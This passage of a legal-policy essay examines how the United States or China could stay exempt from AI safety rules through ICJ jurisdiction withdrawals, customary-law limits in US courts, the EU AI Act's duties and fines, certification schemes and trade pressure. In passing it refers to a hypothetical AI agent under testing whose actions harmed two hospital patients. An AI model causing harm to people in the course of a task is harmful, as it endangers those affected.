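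France and the United States both withdrew their acceptance of the Court's compulsory jurisdiction because of particular cases. France withdrew in January 1974, while the nuclear testing cases were pending, but a withdrawal affects only later cases, so the Court could still rule that December. The United States tried to act before it was sued. On 6 April 1984 it changed its acceptance to exclude disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued three days later, relying on its own acceptance and that of the United States, as the International Court of Justice (1984) recorded. The Court held that the United States was bound by its promise to give six months' notice of any such change. On 7 October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance altogether.

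A state can also exclude a single subject from the Court's jurisdiction. In February 2017, four months after the Marshall Islands' disarmament case against it failed, Britain excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented to the Court's jurisdiction and took part. A government that wanted to stay under the Court's jurisdiction on other matters could similarly exclude frontier AI.

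Germany accepts compulsory jurisdiction, but it could not sue the United States over the hospital break-in, because the United States does not accept it. Most cases involving the United States have relied on treaty clauses instead, and a country that stayed out of an AI treaty would not be bound by its disputes clause. A judgment against the United States or China would also be hard to enforce, because the winning state has to turn to the Security Council, where both countries have vetoes. In October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment. An exemption would therefore add little to the protection from lawsuits that these two countries already have.

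Advisory opinions are a greater risk to these powers, because the International Court of Justice can give them without any state's consent. The General Assembly requested the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons even though the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against doing so. Such opinions are not binding, but they can change what a government does. When the Assembly asked about the Chagos Islands, Britain objected that it had never agreed to litigate its dispute with Mauritius. The Court answered anyway in 2019 and found that Britain should give up the islands. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty transferring sovereignty to Mauritius.

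A majority of the Assembly could similarly ask the Court what international law requires of states whose companies build frontier AI. The Court might confirm a general duty without deciding whether any state was exempt, so an objector would do better to argue its exemption at the hearings than to boycott them as France did in the nuclear testing cases. Supporters of a rule would also take a risk by asking too early. In 1996 the Court found no specific ban on nuclear weapons, and it could likewise find no specific rule on AI.

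### Custom in American courts

Victims of an AI accident might try an American court instead. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court called international law "part of our law" and ruled against the U.S. Navy's seizure of two Cuban fishing boats during the war with Spain. In 1798 an English judge had described sparing such boats as a mere courtesy, but the Court held that a century of practice had turned it into law. The Court also said that judges turn to custom only if no treaty covers the question and no "controlling executive or legislative act or judicial decision" settles it, a limit that has since become more important than the result.

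In 1986 a federal appeals court used that limit to rule against Cubans who had arrived by boat in 1980 and were being detained indefinitely without hearings. They argued that international law forbids prolonged arbitrary detention. The judges answered that the attorney general's decision to hold them was a controlling executive act, even without an order from the president. The ruling binds courts in only one region, but Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Garcia-Mir v. Meese*, note that many courts now cite it for the principle that executive decrees outrank international law.

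The presidential order of June 2026, which made testing before release voluntary, could well count as a controlling act of this kind. A bare State Department statement rejecting a duty is less clearly an "act", though judges would probably give it weight. Congress can also override custom by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. Such a statute would bind American judges, but only an exemption would release the United States from its duty to other states.

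An exemption would make some difference in American courts, which try to read statutes so that they do not violate international law. If Congress passed a vaguely worded AI law, lawyers could ask a judge to read it in line with a customary duty to test, and an exemption would weaken that argument. An exemption could also affect state law. *Customary International Law in United States Courts* (Born 2017) describes a long dispute between "modernists", who think that custom is federal law and overrides conflicting state law, and "revisionists", who think that it generally is not federal law unless Congress or a treaty makes it so. If the modernists are right, a customary duty could displace a state law that shielded developers, unless the federal government had rejected the duty.

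Private victims now have almost no way to enforce custom directly. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court for wrongs committed "in violation of the law of nations". Members of the Falun Gong religious movement sued Cisco under it, alleging that the company's surveillance technology had helped China persecute them. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute. Earlier rulings had barred claims about conduct abroad and claims against foreign corporations, which would include Chinese developers.

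None of this protects a company from ordinary law. The families of the two patients in the hospital example could sue the developer for negligence, in Germany or in California, without relying on custom. The developer could not use the United States' status as a persistent objector as a defense.

### Selling a frontier model in Europe

Foreign legislation would limit an exempt country's companies much more than custom would. Suppose a Californian company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and wants to sell access to it in France and Germany. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The table lists the company's main duties under the Act as of December 2026.

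| What brings the duty into play | What the company must do | Maximum fine (whichever figure is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Offering any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and appoint a representative in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Passing the 10²⁵ threshold | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | The same |
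| Running a chatbot on the model | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content | The same |
| Any use of AI | Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The second row covers much of what a customary rule on testing and incident reporting might require. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that these developers must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way.

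The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on models, so the company would deal mainly with one regulator rather than 27 national ones. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, obtain access to the model to evaluate it and require the company to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). As a last resort, it can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that a developer can be fined merely for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a 3% fine would be €1.2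 billion.

The company's duties under the AI Act follow from its decision to sell in Europe, and governments have wide authority over their own markets, so the United States would have only a weak complaint that Europe was regulating tests carried out in California. An exemption from custom would not change these duties, because the Act is legislation and binds the company whether or not a customary rule exists.

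The company could avoid the Act by keeping its models out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said that it would not release its next multimodal models there because European regulation was too unpredictable. The Act also has little effect on a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories in the United States. The agent in the hospital example was still being tested, so European regulators might have had no power over the developer until after the harm occurred. In such cases a customary duty on the American government would be hard for foreign law to replace, so an exemption from it would matter more.

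### Certification as the price of access

Some researchers want governments to use their markets deliberately to spread safety rules. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. Eventually, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate. The bans would then apply by default, so governments would have to coordinate to stop enforcing them, rather than to enforce them as is usual. National regulators would inspect the companies, which should ease fears of foreign inspectors learning trade secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a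 simpler version, in which middle powers admit AI agents to their markets only if the agents meet certain standards.

Aviation shows that a system of certifying countries can work. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international safety standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the agency restored the country's rating in September 2023. This restriction gave Mexico a strong reason to fix the problem, and objecting to a customary rule would not have lifted it.

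Trade law would restrict an AI version of this scheme without ruling it out. The closest precedent is a US ban in the 1990s on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that conservation could justify such a ban, but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then changed its rules to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the judges upheld the revised ban in 2001.

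By that reasoning, an importing country would have to accept American or Chinese testing that worked as well as its own, and to negotiate with both governments in good faith. It could not simply demand the European model. Governments can also invoke a security exception, although WTO panels have refused to let them decide alone when it applies. The WTO's appeal body stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade law is therefore a weaker obstacle than it was, but it offers less protection from retaliation.

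The practical obstacles are greater. If the United States were uncertified, a ban on goods made with American AI would cover much of the world's software and many other products. Importing countries would suffer immediately, before any safety benefit. Threatening to withhold chips would be just as awkward, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. The United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands seems likely to risk its relationship with Washington over a safety certificate, even though the Netherlands signed the Paris text in November. China is more vulnerable, and American export controls already restrict its chip supply for other reasons.

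### Pressure in the other direction

A leading power can also use its market to make other countries drop rules it dislikes, without needing a legal exemption. Canada had adopted a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. The United States had no exemption from the tax, but on 27 June President Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of it. Two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

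The same method can stop an international rule before it is adopted. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, one of the bodies on which Trager and colleagues modelled their proposal, met to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. China also has leverage. The same month, it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

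These episodes are a serious objection to relying on market access, but they don't show that such pressure always works. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it had little room to resist. The EU is less dependent. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral, with fees and restrictions over EU digital rules. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, though European manufacturers had also lobbied for a delay. But enforcement of the duties on frontier models began on schedule in August 2026. Fining an American developer a billion euros would take more resolve.
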